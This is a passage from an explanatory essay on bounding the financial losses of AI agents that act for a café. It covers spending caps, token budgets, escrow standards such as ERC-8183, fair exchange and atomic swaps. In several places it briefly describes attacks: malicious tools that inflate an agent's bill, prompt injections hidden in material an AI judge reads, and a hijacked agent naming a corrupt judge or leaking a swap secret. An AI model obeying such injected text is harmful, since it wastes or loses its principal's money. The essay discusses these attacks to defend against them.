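Customers who use commercial spending caps often have to set this reserve themselves. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* warns that its caps do not take effect instantly. Requests already under way finish and incur charges, storage and other lasting resources continue to cost money, and the customer pays any excess. *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, also from Google, puts the delay at about ten minutes for the Gemini API, through which programs use Google's models. If the café's agents could spend at most $3 a minute, the owner would need to set the cap $30 below the real limit, with a further margin for unfinished requests and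 for longer delays, since ten minutes is not a guaranteed maximum. No reserve is large enough if nothing limits how fast the agents can spend.

### The agent's own bill

The café may also have to pay for running the agent. Model providers usually charge by the token, meaning a short piece of text, not a unit of cryptocurrency. A call's price depends on how much the model writes, so software that reserves money before the call has to estimate the call's maximum price.

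*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) documents how often agent software gets this wrong. Khan selected 21 open-source projects that were popular on GitHub and either offered a budget setting or had a complaint about runaway costs. Khan then searched their problem reports for terms such as "budget" and "infinite loop", found 167 candidates, and kept 110. Khan counts 63 of these as confirmed overruns. Most of the others concern missing features that maintainers acknowledged or users requested.

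Two people independently labelled the reports as fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, maintainers' comments or feature requests. Their agreement was high (0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but it was much lower for causes (0.44), so the counts by cause are rough. Retry loops were the most common cause, with 27 of the 110 reports, and 11 reports involved handing work to sub-agents. One user reported the largest loss, about $2,150. The catalogue shows that overruns recur across many projects, but it can't be used to estimate how common they are because Khan looked for projects with signs of budget trouble.

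Khan then reproduced the race between sub-agents. Three sub-agents each made one model call costing 23 units (a unit is a thousandth of a cent). The safe versions reserved 31 units per call because the exact price was unknown in advance.

| How the sub-agents shared the budget | Budget | Calls allowed | Spent | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One budget, no lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
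| One budget, locked | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Split equally | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Split equally | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

Without a lock, all three sub-agents checked the budget before any of them recorded a cost. Khan set the model to give nearly the same output each time, so the 30 runs show how the race works but are weak evidence of how often it happens in practice. The split versions used Rust, a programming language whose compiler rejects a program that tries to spend the same budget twice. A correctly locked program in Python, a more common language for agents, kept to the budget just as well, so Rust's advantage is that a programmer cannot forget the protection.

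Attackers can also run up the bill. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, built a malicious tool that drew agents into long chains of calls and raised the cost of a query by up to 658 times. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, exploited the way many agents resend earlier tool results to the model with every new call, so that the provider charges for the same text repeatedly. Their most expensive attack session cost $3.40 at list prices, compared with $0.025 for the most expensive normal session. They also audited 95 public repositories of code that connects agents to tools and found that only one limited cost.

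A reservation limits the damage from such attacks without detecting them, provided its estimates are true maximums. Khan's method does not meet this condition for models that produce hidden reasoning, which the customer pays for but does not see. The method assumes that the provider will charge for no more output than the caller's stated maximum, but hidden reasoning can fall outside that maximum and amount to 5 to 50 times the visible text. For these models, Khan recommends using the provider's own limit on reasoning as the main control.

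The method also relies on the provider to report usage correctly. In a simulation where the provider reported half the true cost, 666 of 1,000 sessions went over budget, and the average overspend across all sessions was 14%. When the provider reported a fifth of the true cost, every session went over budget, by 138% on average. Checking the true bill after every three calls cut that average to 23%, but 593 sessions still went over budget.

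### The price of a stricter guarantee

Keeping the ledger takes almost no time. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) measured a median of 2.6 millionths of a second to reserve and confirm an amount for one agent in a large group. The main drawback is that reserved money cannot pay for anything else. In Khan's experiment, two calls would together have cost 46 units, within the budget of 60, but the locked version allowed only one because the two reservations came to 62.

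Khan's default estimator reserves four to six times the actual cost. At six times, a company that runs 1,000 sessions a day at an average of $0.50 would reserve $3,000 a day to cover $500 of use. If the account is prepaid, the company cannot use that money elsewhere. If the company pays afterwards, no cash is tied up, but the budget still runs out sooner and the software may refuse work the company could afford. A more exact estimator reserves 1 to 1.1 times the cost, but it adds about one to two seconds to each call.

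The rules also differ in when they let the software release money. Ciliberto and colleagues' rule never lowers an entry, so the entry for the café's roaster stays at $120 even though the roaster charged $118. Zhu and Wang count a settled payment at its actual cost and only an uncertain one at its maximum. That would free $2 once the roaster's charge was final. It would also free the full $150 for the milk if the dairy's payment provider proved that the payment had failed, though the café would have to trust that evidence.

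Old reservations also remain when a new month begins. If the owner opened a $600 budget for December while $180 of November's reservations remained unpaid, up to $780 could leave the account in December without exceeding either month's budget. To keep payments within $600 each calendar month, the owner would have to start December with $420.

Agents that must keep working when they lose contact with the ledger need even more money set aside. Zhu and Wang prove that such agents cannot safely share an unallocated amount, because neither can tell whether the other has spent it. The café could give each sub-agent $75 of the remaining $150, but then neither could place a $120 order. The code that divides the budget must also check the shares. *Concordat* (2026) describes software for agents that hand work to one another. The software subtracts the sub-agent's share from the parent's budget, but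 an early version accepted negative shares, so giving a sub-agent −$100 would have added $100 to the parent's budget. The developers fixed this in the next version.

A principal can free up more money by accepting a weaker guarantee. In its simulation, *The Irreversibility Budget* treats purchases as partly recoverable and reserves 52% of the price, enough to cover the loss in 95% of cases. A $600 budget could then support about $1,150 of purchases at the same time. If none of that money could be recovered, the café would lose all $1,150, nearly twice its budget.

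## Escrow that pays only after delivery

A budget limits what the café can spend but doesn't ensure that it gets what it pays for. Suppose the café's agent orders 1,000 custom coffee-bag labels for $150. If the café pays first, the printer can keep the money and send nothing, and if the printer delivers first, the café can keep the labels and never pay. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure*, produced both outcomes in x402, a protocol for small agent payments, by making a step fail partway through. In both test cases, the seller did the work and never got paid under x402's default order, while the buyer paid and got nothing when payment came first.

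Under escrow, a third party or a smart contract holds the $150, pays the printer if a judge confirms delivery, and otherwise refunds the café. Escrow therefore acts on two of the four terms of loss together: payments made and value received. If the contract runs correctly and the judge is always right, the café never pays for labels that don't meet the order.

### An order in escrow, step by step

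*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for escrowed agent jobs on Ethereum, a blockchain that runs smart contracts. Every job has a client (here, the café), a provider (the printer) and an evaluator (the judge). The judge may be a person, a company, an AI agent or another smart contract. The café names the judge when it creates the order, and the draft provides no way to replace the judge later.

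| State | Who can move the order on | What the café loses if others stop | What the printer loses if others stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | The café, by paying into escrow or cancelling | Time | Time |
| Funded | The printer, by reporting delivery; the judge, by rejecting early | Use of its $150 until the deadline | Nothing, since the café cannot withdraw the money |
| Delivered | The judge, by approving or rejecting | Use of its $150 until the deadline | The labels and the $150, if the judge never answers |

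The order can end in three ways. If the judge approves, the contract releases the $150 to the printer, minus any fees. If the judge rejects, the contract refunds the café. If the deadline passes first, anyone can trigger a refund, so the café can get its money back even if its agent has stopped working. All three outcomes are final, and the draft has no appeal process.

The café should claim its refund soon after the deadline. Sun and colleagues ran the draft's escrow code and found that a late approval still releases the money if nobody has claimed the refund. The café should also keep the $150 reserved in its budget until the refund arrives.

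### Why somebody has to be trusted

Research on fair exchange shows that the café and the printer cannot do without a third party by exchanging a little at a time. In a simpler sale, the printer would send only the label artwork, as a file, in return for a digital payment. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner (2003), in *Fair Exchange*, require three things of a protocol for such a sale. Two honest parties who both want the exchange must be able to complete it. The protocol must always end for an honest party, in either success or cancellation. If one side cheats, the honest side must not lose anything valuable.

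If the café and the printer use a protocol with no third party, there is always a moment when one side has the other's item and can stop before handing over its own. They send messages in turn, and each message gives new information only to the side that receives it, so one of them must get what it wants first. Splitting the file and the payment into smaller pieces changes when this moment comes but doesn't remove it.

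Even and Yacobi made this argument in 1980, and Rabin made it independently in 1981. It holds even if every message arrives on time. Pagnia and Gärtner proved a different result in 1999. *Fair Exchange*, a later overview by Torabi Dashti and Mauw, distinguishes it from the first because it does not depend on anyone cheating. On a network with no limit on delays, a party that hears nothing cannot tell whether the other side has crashed or is just slow. Pagnia and Gärtner showed that any solution to fair exchange would also solve consensus, the problem of getting separate computers to agree on one value. Earlier work had proved consensus impossible on such a network if even one computer may crash, so fair exchange is impossible there too.

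Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that even when delays have a known limit, fair exchange requires a participant that everyone trusts in advance. A smart contract meets this requirement by serving as the trusted third party, so the café has to trust the contract's code and the computers that run the blockchain. Pagnia and colleagues point out that one trusted party can hold the items while another checks them. ERC-8183 divides the work this way, so the café has to trust both the contract and the judge.

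### Calling the third party only in a dispute

A third party that handles every exchange adds cost and delay. An optimistic protocol involves it only if something goes wrong. Pagnia and colleagues describe a method that would work as follows for the artwork:

1. The printer encrypts the file with a random key, then encrypts that key so that only the third party can read it. It sends both to the café with a signed description of the sale.
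2. The café checks the signature and pays.
3. The printer sends the key, and the café opens the file.
4. If the key never arrives, the café shows the third party that it has paid, and the third party decrypts the key.

The café cannot tell before paying whether the encrypted file contains artwork or junk. If it is junk, the third party can prove that the printer cheated but cannot produce the artwork. *Optimistic Fair Exchange of Digital Signatures* (Asokan, Shoup and Waidner, 1998) solves this problem for signatures, which can represent items such as electronic cheques and airline tickets. Each side first sends its signature in an encrypted form that the other side can check but not read. Both then know that the third party could recover the real signature if necessary.

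Either side can also have the third party end the exchange without the other's cooperation. Earlier optimistic protocols used time limits instead, which could leave one side waiting if they were too long or expose the other to cheating if they were too short.

These protocols work only if the third party can produce the missing item or take back the one already sent. It can't produce a box of printed labels, and nobody can reverse a blockchain payment. If the café pays for physical labels in tokens, it therefore has to put the tokens in escrow before the printer starts work.

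Escrow can still use an optimistic rule like the one Sun and colleagues describe, which accepts a result unless somebody challenges it within a set time. This avoids paying a judge on most orders, but it changes who loses if nobody responds. The printer goes unpaid under ERC-8183 if nobody responds after delivery, whereas under an optimistic rule a café that failed to object in time would pay $150 for blank labels.

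### Current escrow standards for agents

ERC-8183 grew out of the Agent Commerce Protocol (ACP), the escrow system of Virtuals Protocol, a platform for AI agents. ACP also holds a payment until an evaluator has assessed the work. According to the software vendor Ethernal, Virtuals asked Davide Crapis of the Ethereum Foundation to help turn its internal system into a neutral standard, and they submitted the draft in February 2026. EtherWorld's *World Chain Adopts ERC-8183 as Commerce Layer for AI Agents* reports that World Chain, a blockchain built around proof that its users are human, adopted the standard in March. Jobs there can require the evaluator to be a verified human.

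Sun and colleagues note that neither design has an established way for a provider to get paid for good work if the judge refuses to answer. ERC-8183 protects the client better in this respect. A client may attach a program, called a hook, that runs during most steps of the job. A faulty hook can block the job, but under the draft it cannot block the refund after the deadline.

The draft's reference code, which developers can copy, has weaknesses that matter for a bound:

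- The draft's text requires the client to state the expected price when it pays into escrow, and the contract to refuse if the price has changed. The reference code omits this check, so the printer could raise the price from $150 to $600 just before the café's payment goes through. The café can protect itself by authorising the contract to take only $150 of its tokens.
- An administrator can replace the contract's code while the contract holds customers' money.
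- Any fee for the judge comes out of the price and is due only on approval. A judge who rejects bad labels earns nothing.

### What happens when the judge is wrong

If a judge approves a box of blank labels, the contract pays the printer $150 and the café gets nothing of value. The worst-case loss is therefore the whole $150, the same as without escrow. Escrow improves on a spending limit only if we assume that nobody can fool or corrupt the judge.

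*SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (2026) lists four ways to corrupt a judge in ACP or ERC-8183. A seller can bribe the judge or secretly control it. An attacker can also fill the pool of available judges with fake identities, or get ahead of the transaction that assigns a judge and insert a different judge.

The café's own agent could also be hijacked and name the printer's accomplice as judge. A bound has to hold however the agent behaves, so the owner should set the list of acceptable judges where the agent can't change it, as with a spending limit.

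ERC-8183 also lets the client act as judge. If the café's owner approves each delivery with a key that the agent cannot use, no money leaves escrow without the owner's consent. This protects the café well, but a dishonest owner could reject good labels, keep them and take the refund. A printer that doesn't know the café may refuse these terms.

#### Automatic checks

Some work has an answer that a program can check exactly. Sun and colleagues tested ERC-8183 on jobs that asked for a document's digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents. They compared three ways of deciding whether to pay:

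| Who decides | Wrong work paid for | Correct work paid for |
|---|---|---|
| A judge with a free choice | 12 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| A judge bound by an automatic check | 0 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| An automatic check that the provider can start | 0 of 12 | 16 of 16 |

The researchers designed the cases to provoke failures, so the table shows which failures each arrangement permits, not how common they are. The automatic check stopped every wrong payment. At first, providers could still go unpaid if the judge stayed silent. The researchers fixed this by letting providers start the check themselves.

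Automatic checks can also reject good work because of its format. Eight AI models made 64 attempts at similar jobs and calculated the right fingerprint every time, but nine of their final answers broke the submission rules.

A program can check only what somebody has specified exactly. Pagnia and colleagues imagine a buyer who checks a text on some subject by searching it for keywords. A seller who knows this can pass the check with junk that contains the keywords. In the labels example, a program could confirm that a courier delivered a parcel to the café, but a parcel of blank paper would also pass. Even a contract that requires a mathematical proof can confirm only the condition somebody wrote down.

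#### Human arbiters and juries

A person can open the parcel and see whether the labels are the right colour and stick to the bags. This takes time, which may be worth more than a $150 order. A remote arbiter depends on evidence from the two sides, and a dishonest printer can submit photographs of somebody else's labels.

Kleros, a blockchain arbitration service, has a jury decide each dispute. People who want to serve lock up tokens, and those who lock up more are more likely to be selected. Sun and colleagues explain that splitting the same tokens among many accounts doesn't increase anyone's influence. Someone who owns a large share of the tokens can still get many seats.

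#### AI evaluators

AI judges are cheap enough for small orders, but they make many mistakes. Sun and colleagues gave 14 models 120 answers to users' requests, which people had already rated for helpfulness. By those ratings, 72 answers fell below the pass mark and 48 met it. The four Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, did as follows:

| Model | Poor answers approved | Good answers not approved |
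|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 57 of 72 (79%) | 4 of 48 (8%) |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 28 of 72 (39%) | 17 of 48 (35%) |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 19 of 72 (26%) | 19 of 48 (40%) |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 16 of 72 (22%) | 25 of 48 (52%) |

The models that approved fewer poor answers also rejected more good ones. Another model, GLM-5.3, gave no usable decision on 39 of the 120 answers, mostly because it ran out of space for its reasoning. Under ERC-8183, each of those jobs would end in a refund at the deadline, even if the work was good.

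The researchers passed the decisions of all 14 models and two committees through an ERC-8183 escrow, and all 3,840 settlements followed the judge's decision. The contract worked as designed, even when it paid for poor work that the judge had approved.

These error rates may not carry over to the café. The three Qwen3.5 models are small, and helpfulness is a vaguer standard than an order for 1,000 labels of a stated size, so a stronger model with a precise order might do much better. But nobody in this test was trying to fool the judge. In a real sale, the seller writes much of what the judge reads and can hide a prompt injection in it.

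#### Voting

Several judges are better than one only if they make different mistakes. When Sun and colleagues required both Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 E4B, a Google model, to approve an answer, 17 of Qwen's 19 wrong approvals still went through. The other two were stopped only because Gemma gave no usable vote, so it caught none of Qwen's mistakes. Adding a third model and deciding by majority doubled the wrong approvals to 34. Requiring all three to approve reduced them to 13 but held back more good answers.

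The researchers also give a formula for the value of extra judges. If *n* equally accurate judges make errors with a correlation of *ρ* between each pair, averaging their votes reduces random error only as much as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges would. With a correlation of 0.3, seven judges count as 2.5, and no number of judges counts as more than about 3.3. Suppose each judge is wrong 20% of the time, and in 30% of cases they all copy the same judgement. The whole committee is then wrong together in at least 6% of cases, no matter how many members it has.

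#### Reputation and bonds

Crapis and colleagues recommend choosing judges for high-value jobs by reputation, or requiring them to put money at risk. For reputation, they suggest ERC-8004, a public registry of feedback on agents. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found that the median cost of faking or destroying a reputation there was about 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on two cheaper blockchains. It also flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as coordinated fake accounts.

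A bond is money that a judge loses for approving bad work. Suppose a dishonest seller gains *g* from a false approval and needs *t* judges to vote for it. Each judge who does so loses a bond of *b* with probability *q*. Sun and colleagues show that the bond deters bribery if

*b* > *g* / (*tq*).

For the $150 order with one judge and a 50% chance of punishment, the bond must exceed $300. If the chance is 5%, the bond must exceed $3,000. When the dispute is about whether the labels look attractive, it may be impossible to prove that a judge lied, and then no bond is large enough. The formula also assumes that judges care only about money, and a bond does not prevent honest mistakes.

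### Deposits from both sides

Another approach needs no judge and makes cheating expensive for both sides. Torabi Dashti and Mauw give the example of a taxi passenger who tears a €100 note in half, gives the driver one half and promises the other on arrival. The driver has a reason to complete the trip, and the passenger gains nothing by keeping a useless half. But this works only if both care about their own money. Out of malice, the passenger can still withhold the second half, or the driver can abandon the trip once the note is torn.

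Escrow contracts can use deposits in a similar way. Wang mentions a design by Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari in which both sides put one down. In a simple version for the labels, the café pays in $300, the $150 price plus a $150 deposit, and the printer deposits $150. When the café confirms delivery, the printer receives $300 and the café gets its $150 deposit back. If the café never confirms, all $450 stays in the contract permanently.

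A café that has received good labels will confirm, because otherwise it loses its deposit. If the labels are blank, a café that cares only about money will still confirm, because refusing costs it $300 and confirming costs it $150. The printer can predict this and send blank labels.

The café can exploit the printer too. After receiving good labels, it could refuse to confirm unless the printer sends back $100. The printer would otherwise lose its $150 deposit and the $150 price, so it is better off paying. Economists call this a hold-up problem, where one side has committed money it cannot recover alone and the other can then demand better terms.

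The deposit also raises the café's worst-case loss from $150 to $300. The café would lose that much if a malicious printer sent nothing and the café refused to confirm. A judge could break the deadlock by awarding the printer's deposit to the café, but the outcome would then again depend on the judge's accuracy.

### Money and access that the agent needs first

Escrow suits the label order because the printer does not need the café's $150 to do the work. It protects the customer much less when a job requires their money or property before anyone can check the result. Hua and colleagues say escrow alone is insufficient for such tasks.

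Escrow can protect a client's fee without protecting the money an agent trades, as an example in the draft ERC-8183 shows. Suppose the café hires a trading agent to convert $400 of USDC into another token for a $5 fee. Under the hook the draft describes for such jobs, the $5 goes into escrow when the café funds the job, but the $400 goes straight to the trading agent. The trading agent must deposit the converted tokens before it can report the job as done. If it keeps the $400 and never reports back, the café gets back only its $5 fee at the deadline. If it deposits the tokens and the judge rejects the job, the hook returns them to the trading agent, and the café again gets back only its fee.

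Longer financial tasks fit this kind of escrow even less well. In the online discussion of *ERC-8183*, one participant gives the example of an investment strategy that starts with the provider opening a position. A job with one payment, one delivery and one verdict doesn't suit work that continues after that first step.

Escrow cannot take back access to information either. If the café orders address labels for its loyalty-card members, the printer needs their names and addresses before it can start, and it still has them after the café gets its $150 back.

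## Atomic swaps between parties who do not trust each other

Escrow for the café's labels needed a judge because a program can't check what is inside a parcel. When both sides of a trade are tokens, the blockchain records whether each side has delivered, so smart contracts can replace the judge. Suppose the café receives a refund of 275 euro tokens from an Italian equipment supplier and wants dollars instead. Its agent finds a trader who will give 300 dollar tokens for them, which is what they are worth when the two agree.

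If both kinds of token were on one blockchain, a single contract could make the exchange. Van der Meyden (2018) describes one in *On the specification and verification of atomic swap smart contracts*. Each side deposits its tokens, and once both deposits are in, anyone can trigger the exchange, which pays both sides at once. Until then, either side can cancel and take back its own deposit.

Tokens on different blockchains are harder to exchange because a contract on one blockchain has no access to what happens on another. An atomic swap uses two contracts, one on each blockchain, that release their tokens when given the same secret. The two blockchains together act as the third party that fair exchange requires.

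### A lock that opens with a secret

A hash function turns any data into a short code of fixed length, called its hash. Anyone can calculate a number's hash almost instantly, but recovering the number from its hash would take an impossible amount of computing. Somebody can therefore publish the hash of a secret number without revealing it, and others can check the number against the hash once they see it. A timelock is a contract rule that depends on the time, such as "refund the depositor after noon on Wednesday".

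A hashed timelock contract combines the two. It holds a deposit and stores a recipient, a hash *h* and a deadline *t*. If the recipient submits a secret *s* before *t* and the hash of *s* is *h*, the contract pays the recipient. Otherwise the depositor can take the tokens back after *t*.

The café's swap has four steps, with both deadlines running from noon on Monday:

1. The trader picks a random secret and calculates its hash. At noon on Monday, the trader deposits 300 dollar tokens in a contract that will pay the café if it shows the secret within 48 hours, by noon on Wednesday.
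2. The café's agent checks that contract and deposits 275 euro tokens in a contract on the other blockchain. This contract has the same hash and will pay the trader if the trader shows the secret within 24 hours, by noon on Tuesday.
3. The trader checks the café's contract, sends it the secret and receives the 275 euro tokens. The secret is now on a public blockchain.
4. The café's agent copies the secret, sends it to the trader's contract and receives the 300 dollar tokens.

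| Who stops, and when | Trader ends with | Café ends with |
|---|---|---|
| The café, before depositing | 300 dollar tokens, back on Wednesday | 275 euro tokens, never locked |
| The trader, before revealing the secret | 300 dollar tokens, back on Wednesday | 275 euro tokens, back on Tuesday |
| The café, after the trader reveals the secret | 275 euro tokens, plus 300 dollar tokens back on Wednesday | Nothing |
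| Nobody | 275 euro tokens | 300 dollar tokens |

The deadlines must differ because the café learns the secret only when the trader uses it. If both contracts expired at noon on Tuesday, the trader could claim the euros at 11:59 and take back the dollars a minute later. The 24-hour gap gives the café a full day to claim the dollars, even if the trader waits until the last moment. The trader must also deposit first, because the trader knows the secret from the start and could otherwise take the euros without putting up any dollars.

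The 48- and 24-hour deadlines come from an example in *Hedging Against Sore Loser Attacks in Cross-Chain Transactions* (Xue and Herlihy, 2021). The paper defines Δ as the time needed for one party to change a contract and the other to notice, and suggests about 12 hours to be safe. Its basic protocol sets the deadlines at 3Δ and 2Δ, or 36 and 24 hours, so the 48-hour deadline gives the café 12 hours to spare.

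### Herlihy's three guarantees

Herlihy (2018), in *Atomic Cross-Chain Swaps*, gave the first systematic theory of such exchanges. A conforming party is one that follows every step of the protocol on time. Herlihy calls a protocol atomic if it guarantees that:

- if every party conforms, all the transfers take place;
- if some parties deviate, even as a group, no conforming party ends up worse off;
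- no group of parties can gain by deviating.

An outcome is acceptable to a party, leaving it "no worse off", if the party receives everything it was due or gives up nothing. A completed deal and a refund both qualify, as does a windfall such as the trader's in the third row of the table. A party that gives up something without receiving everything it was due is "underwater", and the protocol must never leave a conforming party in that position.

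This definition depends only on which tokens moved, not on what they are worth. If the café gets its 275 euro tokens back on Tuesday, it counts as no worse off, even if the euro has fallen since Monday. Herlihy also leaves out the inconvenience of having tokens locked up in the meantime.

#### Swaps among several parties

Herlihy's theory also covers larger groups. In one example, Carol wants to sell her Cadillac for bitcoins. Alice wants the car but has only a less common cryptocurrency, and Bob will trade bitcoins for Alice's coins. A blockchain records who holds the car's title. Herlihy represents the swap as a directed graph, a diagram with a point for each party and an arrow for each transfer: Alice → Bob → Carol → Alice.

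Alice creates the secret. She deposits her coins first with a deadline of 6Δ, then Bob deposits his bitcoins with a deadline of 5Δ, and Carol deposits her title with a deadline of 4Δ. Alice reveals the secret to collect the title, Carol copies it to collect the bitcoins, and Bob copies it to collect Alice's coins. Bob and Carol each have at least Δ to collect after losing their own deposit. With a Δ of 12 hours, Alice's coins could stay locked for three days.

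The graph must be strongly connected, which means that following the arrows can lead from any party to any other. Suppose Carol also had to pay Dave, who gives nothing to anyone. Alice, Bob and Carol could complete the transfers among themselves and leave Dave out. Carol would then be better off, so the third guarantee fails.

In the original loop, no party gains by cheating because each party's payment depends on the others. If Carol withholds the title, Alice does not reveal the secret that Carol needs to collect Bob's bitcoins. Herlihy proves more generally that a protocol with the first two guarantees also has the third exactly when the graph is strongly connected.

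Ordinary hashed timelock contracts with one secret are enough if some party belongs to every loop in the graph. Otherwise several parties must create secrets, and Herlihy's general protocol uses contracts that store the whole graph and set deadlines according to the route by which each secret arrived. *On HTLC-Based Protocols for Multi-Party Cross-Chain Swaps* (Clark, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) identifies exactly which swaps can still use ordinary contracts when each party may create one secret. The parties must form groups arranged in a tree. Each group needs one member who belongs to all its loops, and in every group except the top one, that member must also belong to the group above.

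### Brokered deals that are not swaps

In a swap, each party must already own what it will hand over, and a broker usually doesn't. *Cross-chain Deals and Adversarial Commerce* (Herlihy, Liskov and Shrira, 2019) gives the example of Alice, who knows that Bob will sell two theatre tickets for 100 coins and that Carol will pay 101. Alice wants to buy the tickets with Carol's coins and keep one coin as commission. She cannot deposit anything at the start, because she owns neither the tickets nor the coins.

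A cross-chain deal handles this by letting parties pass on assets that are still in escrow. Bob deposits the tickets and Carol deposits 101 coins. The contracts then record provisional transfers of the tickets from Bob to Alice to Carol, and of the coins from Carol to Alice, who passes 100 to Bob. Everyone checks the result, so Carol can check that the seats are the ones she wanted. If all three vote to go ahead, the transfers become final. If any vote is missing at the deadline, the contracts return the tickets to Bob and the coins to Carol.

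Each party votes on the blockchain where it expects to be paid, and the other parties copy the vote to the blockchains where they expect to be paid. A vote sent directly by the voter must arrive within Δ of the start of voting. Each time a party forwards the vote, the deadline extends by another Δ, so a party that sees a vote at the last moment still has time to pass it on. Another design has no fixed deadlines and records all votes on one shared blockchain, which every party must rely on.

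Deals cannot guarantee that either all the transfers happen or none do, because nobody can force a dishonest party to finish. In another example, Bob has b-coins and wants c-coins, and Carol wants the reverse. Alice brokers the trade and saves time by paying Carol out of her own b-coins. A virus then infects Alice, who stops answering Bob but carries on as normal with Carol. Bob gets his coins back and Carol gets the coins she wanted, so both outcomes are acceptable. But Alice has paid Carol 100 b-coins and never receives the 101 she expected from Bob. The protocol doesn't protect Alice because, once infected, she no longer follows it.

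### The agent has to conform

The same condition matters to anyone who delegates a swap. The café's agent is one of the parties, so Herlihy's guarantee covers the café only if the agent follows every step on time. If the agent stalls after the trader reveals the secret, the café can lose all 275 tokens even though the contracts worked as designed.

If the agent alone runs the swap, the worst-case loss is therefore everything it can deposit. Stalling is also only one way to fail:

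- The agent might deposit without checking the trader's contract, which could have a different hash, a shorter deadline or a worthless token with a familiar name.
- If the agent is the party that creates the secret, a prompt injection could get it to reveal the secret before the other side has deposited.
- An attacker could knock the agent offline. Herlihy and colleagues describe Alice and Carol losing their connections before they can forward Bob's vote, which leaves Bob with both the tickets and the coins. "Technically", they write, Alice and Carol have deviated by failing to claim in time.

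The single-blockchain contract is safer if an agent crashes. Once both deposits are in, the trader can trigger an exchange that pays both sides, so the café still gets its dollars even if its agent is down. An owner who can choose should therefore prefer a swap on one blockchain.

#### Software that claims and refunds on time

Carrying out a swap needs no judgement, so ordinary software outside the agent can do it. The agent would find a trader and propose terms. A separate program would check the token, amount, recipient, hash and deadline in the trader's contract before depositing the café's tokens. It would then watch both blockchains and either claim the dollars as soon as the secret appeared or take back the euros if the deadline passed. Users of Lightning, a payment network built on hashed timelock contracts, already use programs called watchtowers to monitor contracts while they are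 offline.

The conforming-party condition then applies to a short program that an engineer can inspect, rather than to the agent. The program must be the only way for the café's tokens to leave the wallet, and it must stay online, so the owner might run copies in two places. It also needs a little of each blockchain's own currency to pay transaction fees. The café could lose its 275 tokens if the fee account is empty on Tuesday afternoon.

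A contract's design affects how much the café must trust a watcher. Herlihy's sample contract accepts the secret only from the recipient, so a watcher would need a key that can act for the café. If a contract instead accepted the secret from anyone and always paid the café, a stranger could finish the claim without controlling the money.

*An EVM–Cosmos Bridge for Atomic, Semantic-Preserving Transfer of Environmental Tokens* (Pandolfi, Llambías and González, 2026) applies this idea to a related task, moving one owner's tokens between blockchains. The system locks the original tokens, creates new ones when the owner reveals a secret, and then destroys the originals. If news of the new tokens travels too slowly, the owner can take back the originals after the deadline and have both. The system therefore lets anyone who has seen the secret destroy the originals, and pays that person a bounty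 deposited in advance.

In 50 test transfers over a week, an automatic message completed the last step every time. The median transfer took 97 seconds, while the design allows 30 minutes between the two deadlines. But an exhaustive check of the protocol's possible states showed that when the message fails, the total number of tokens stays correct only if at least one watcher acts in time.

### Paying for a swap that somebody abandons

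A party that follows the protocol can still have its tokens locked up and get nothing in exchange. If the café walks away after the trader deposits, the trader cannot use 300 dollar tokens until Wednesday. If the trader walks away after the café deposits, the café cannot use its euros until Tuesday. Xue and Herlihy call this a sore loser attack and propose that each side first deposit a premium, a small sum that compensates the other if the swap fails.

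Suppose both sides consider $3, or 1% of the trade, fair compensation. The café deposits $3 on the dollar blockchain, and the trader deposits $6 on the euro blockchain. The two sides then make their main deposits and carry out the swap as before.

| What happens | Trader's $6 goes to | Café's $3 goes to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both finish | Trader | Café | No compensation |
| The café walks away after the trader's main deposit | Trader | Trader | Café pays $3 |
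| The trader walks away after the café's main deposit | Café | Trader | Trader pays $3 |
| The café fails to claim after seeing the secret | Trader | Trader | Café loses $3 and its 275 tokens |

The trader has to deposit twice as much because the dollar contract cannot determine who was at fault. If nobody collects the 300 dollar tokens, that contract pays the café's $3 to the trader, even when the trader caused the failure. The trader's extra $3 refunds the café for this.

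Premiums don't remove the problem completely, because the trader deposits the $6 first. If the café then disappears, that money is locked for up to two days without compensation. For large trades, Xue and Herlihy add earlier rounds in which smaller premiums protect larger ones. With premiums of 1%, three rounds reduce the unprotected sum in a $1 million swap to $4. But even one round of premiums moves the last deadline from 3Δ (36 hours) to 6Δ (72 hours).

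### The option that the other side gets free

The trader also benefits from being able to walk away, because once the café has deposited, the trader can watch the exchange rate until Tuesday before deciding whether to reveal the secret. In finance, a right to trade later at a price fixed now is called an option, and people normally pay for it.

| Value of 275 euro tokens on Tuesday | What a profit-seeking trader does | Trader's tokens are worth | Café's tokens are worth |
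|---|---|---|---|
| $315 (up 5%) | Completes the swap | $315 | $300 |
| $285 (down 5%) | Walks away | $300 | $285 |

The café ends up with the dollars or the euros, whichever is worth less. Under Herlihy's definition, the café is no worse off in either case. A 5% move in a day would be unusual between euros and dollars, but many other tokens move that much.

A $3 premium makes up for some of this. In the second row, the trader would still walk away, paying $3 to avoid a $15 loss, and the café would end up with $288 instead of $285. The premium would change the trader's decision only if the euro tokens were worth between $297 and $300. Xue and Herlihy say their main aim is to compensate honest parties rather than deter dishonest ones. They suggest setting premiums with standard formulas for pricing options, which would make the premiums larger for more volatile tokens.

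After the trader makes a deposit, the café has a similar option until it makes its own, and can walk away if the dollar tokens fall in value. Both sides may therefore delay the swap to keep their options for longer. Shorter deadlines would make the options less valuable but leave less time to claim the deposits.

### Claims that miss the deadline

Herlihy's proof assumes that Δ is known and long enough. If a blockchain takes longer than Δ to accept a claim, a party can follow the protocol correctly and still lose its tokens.

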